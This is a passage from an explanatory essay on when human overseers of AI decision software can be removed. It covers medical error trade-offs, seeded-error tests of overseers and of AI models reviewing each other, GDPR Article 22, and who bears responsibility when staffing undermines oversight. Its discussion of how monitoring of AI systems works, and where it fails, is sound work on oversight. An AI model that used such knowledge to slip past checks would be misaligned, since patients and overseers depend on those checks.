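The radiologists make more right decisions but miss 34 more sick children. Relying on the software alone would do less harm if a missed case is more than three times as bad as a false alarm, which seems likely for a condition that can kill. But if only ten of the 1,000 children were sick, a missed case would have to be about 33 times as bad. The study could therefore support removing the radiologists in a children's emergency department and keeping them where the condition is rare. But it included only three radiologists, which is too few to settle what to do in either setting.

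Here the people missed the severe cases, but software can make severe errors too. Wu and colleagues found that following the advice of individual AI systems carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Most of these errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test. An incomplete answer can look just like a complete one, so a patient who receives it directly has little chance of noticing. (Doing nothing carried the same potential in 37% of cases, but most patients' alternative is a doctor.)

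Very rare disasters are even harder to rule out. By the rule of three, testers need 30,000 cases without a fatal mistake to show that software makes such mistakes in fewer than one case in 10,000. Few providers will have that many cases with reliable reference answers. Keeping a person in the loop doesn't solve the problem unless that person catches the mistakes, and testers can use seeded errors to check whether they do.

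A model's performance can also fall when conditions change. When Wu and colleagues altered case details that should not have affected the recommendations, every model's score fell. They did not give the altered cases to physicians, whose scores might also have fallen. But someone who sees the patient may notice a problem that the software can't, such as a mislabeled X-ray from another patient. Doctors could lose some of this advantage if they stop reading X-rays and get out of practice.

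Other safeguards can do some of the overseer's work. Wu and colleagues had AI models review each other's advice, which reduced potential harm when a strong model did the final review. Models from different companies worked better together than models checking their own work, probably because they made partly different mistakes. But a second model may still miss the same errors as the first, so the hospital should test it with seeded errors too.

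Removing the person seems defensible only if the organisation can meet several conditions:

- The software does better alone when testers weight mistakes by harm, and separately on the most severe errors.
- It still does better with new kinds of patients, new equipment and incomplete records.
- Experts regularly check a random sample of its decisions, and someone can stop it the same day.
- Trained staff can take over if it stops working.
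- A named organisation accepts responsibility for its mistakes.
- People affected can have a decision reconsidered by someone with the power to change it.

The fifth condition could make responsibility clearer, because the organisation could no longer blame a doctor who had only 20 seconds to check the result.

### The right to human intervention

Removing the human may be illegal even if it makes decisions more accurate. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A bank that replaced its loan officers with software would therefore need to fit within an exception, however accurate the software was.

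Green points out that the word "solely" creates a loophole, because the rule, read literally, no longer applies once a person clicks "approve". European and British data protection authorities have tried to close it with guidance that human involvement must be meaningful. But under some of the guidance Green reviewed, a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This is a poor measure, because good overseers of accurate software rarely need to disagree with it. A high correction rate on seeded errors would be much better evidence of meaningful involvement.

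Laws that allow fully automated decisions often give people a right to human intervention afterwards. Green thinks this protection is weak because people have to know about the decision, understand that they can challenge it, and live with the harm while they wait. A rejected loan applicant knows about the rejection, but a patient whose fracture the software missed may not know there is anything to challenge.

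The reviewer of a complaint may defer to the software, like any other overseer, but the person complaining can supply new information, such as proof that a debt belongs to someone else with the same name. An organisation that relies on this safeguard should test it by giving its reviewers justified and unjustified complaints and counting how many of each they accept.

### When the design passes and the staffing fails

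Suppose a provider's study gives doctors four minutes per X-ray, and they correct 60% of the software's errors. A hospital buys the software, gives its doctors one minute per X-ray, and finds that they correct only 30%. The provider can point to its study, and the hospital can say it bought a product that had passed the test.

Crootof and colleagues saw this problem in the 2021 draft of the AI Act. They wrote that because the draft divided duties between those who build a system and those who use it, nobody was really responsible for how the person and the system worked together. The final Act requires deployers to support the people who oversee the system, but it doesn't say who is responsible for a combined result like this one.

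The hospital should first find the cause by randomly giving half its doctors four minutes per case and the other half one minute. If the first group corrects 60% of the software's errors and the second 30%, the hospital's staffing is the cause, and it should stop using the software at that pace and pay for the new test. If both groups correct 30%, more time won't help. The hospital's doctors may need training, or the provider may have tested unusually good doctors.

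A provider's published study should state the conditions under which the system passed, such as the time per case, the training and the kinds of patients. A hospital that uses the system under other conditions would have to show that its own arrangement works.

A provider shouldn't be able to escape responsibility by choosing test conditions that its customers can't meet. If one hospital in 50 fails, the problem is probably local, but if 40 fail because they can't spare four minutes, the provider tested under conditions that few hospitals have and should repeat the study at a realistic pace.

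The individual overseer should rarely bear the consequences of a failed test. Crootof and colleagues describe how Boeing first blamed the pilots after two 737 Max crashes killed 346 people. Investigators later found that the automated flight control system had a design flaw and that Boeing had misled the regulator about the system, which left the pilots' training materials incomplete. In another example, US doctors have to consult a risk score before prescribing opioids. The company behind the score insists that the score doesn't replace the doctor's judgement, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. If these doctors failed a test by accepting wrong scores, neither a new screen nor more training would remove that risk. The authorities would have to protect doctors who overrule a score for good medical reasons.
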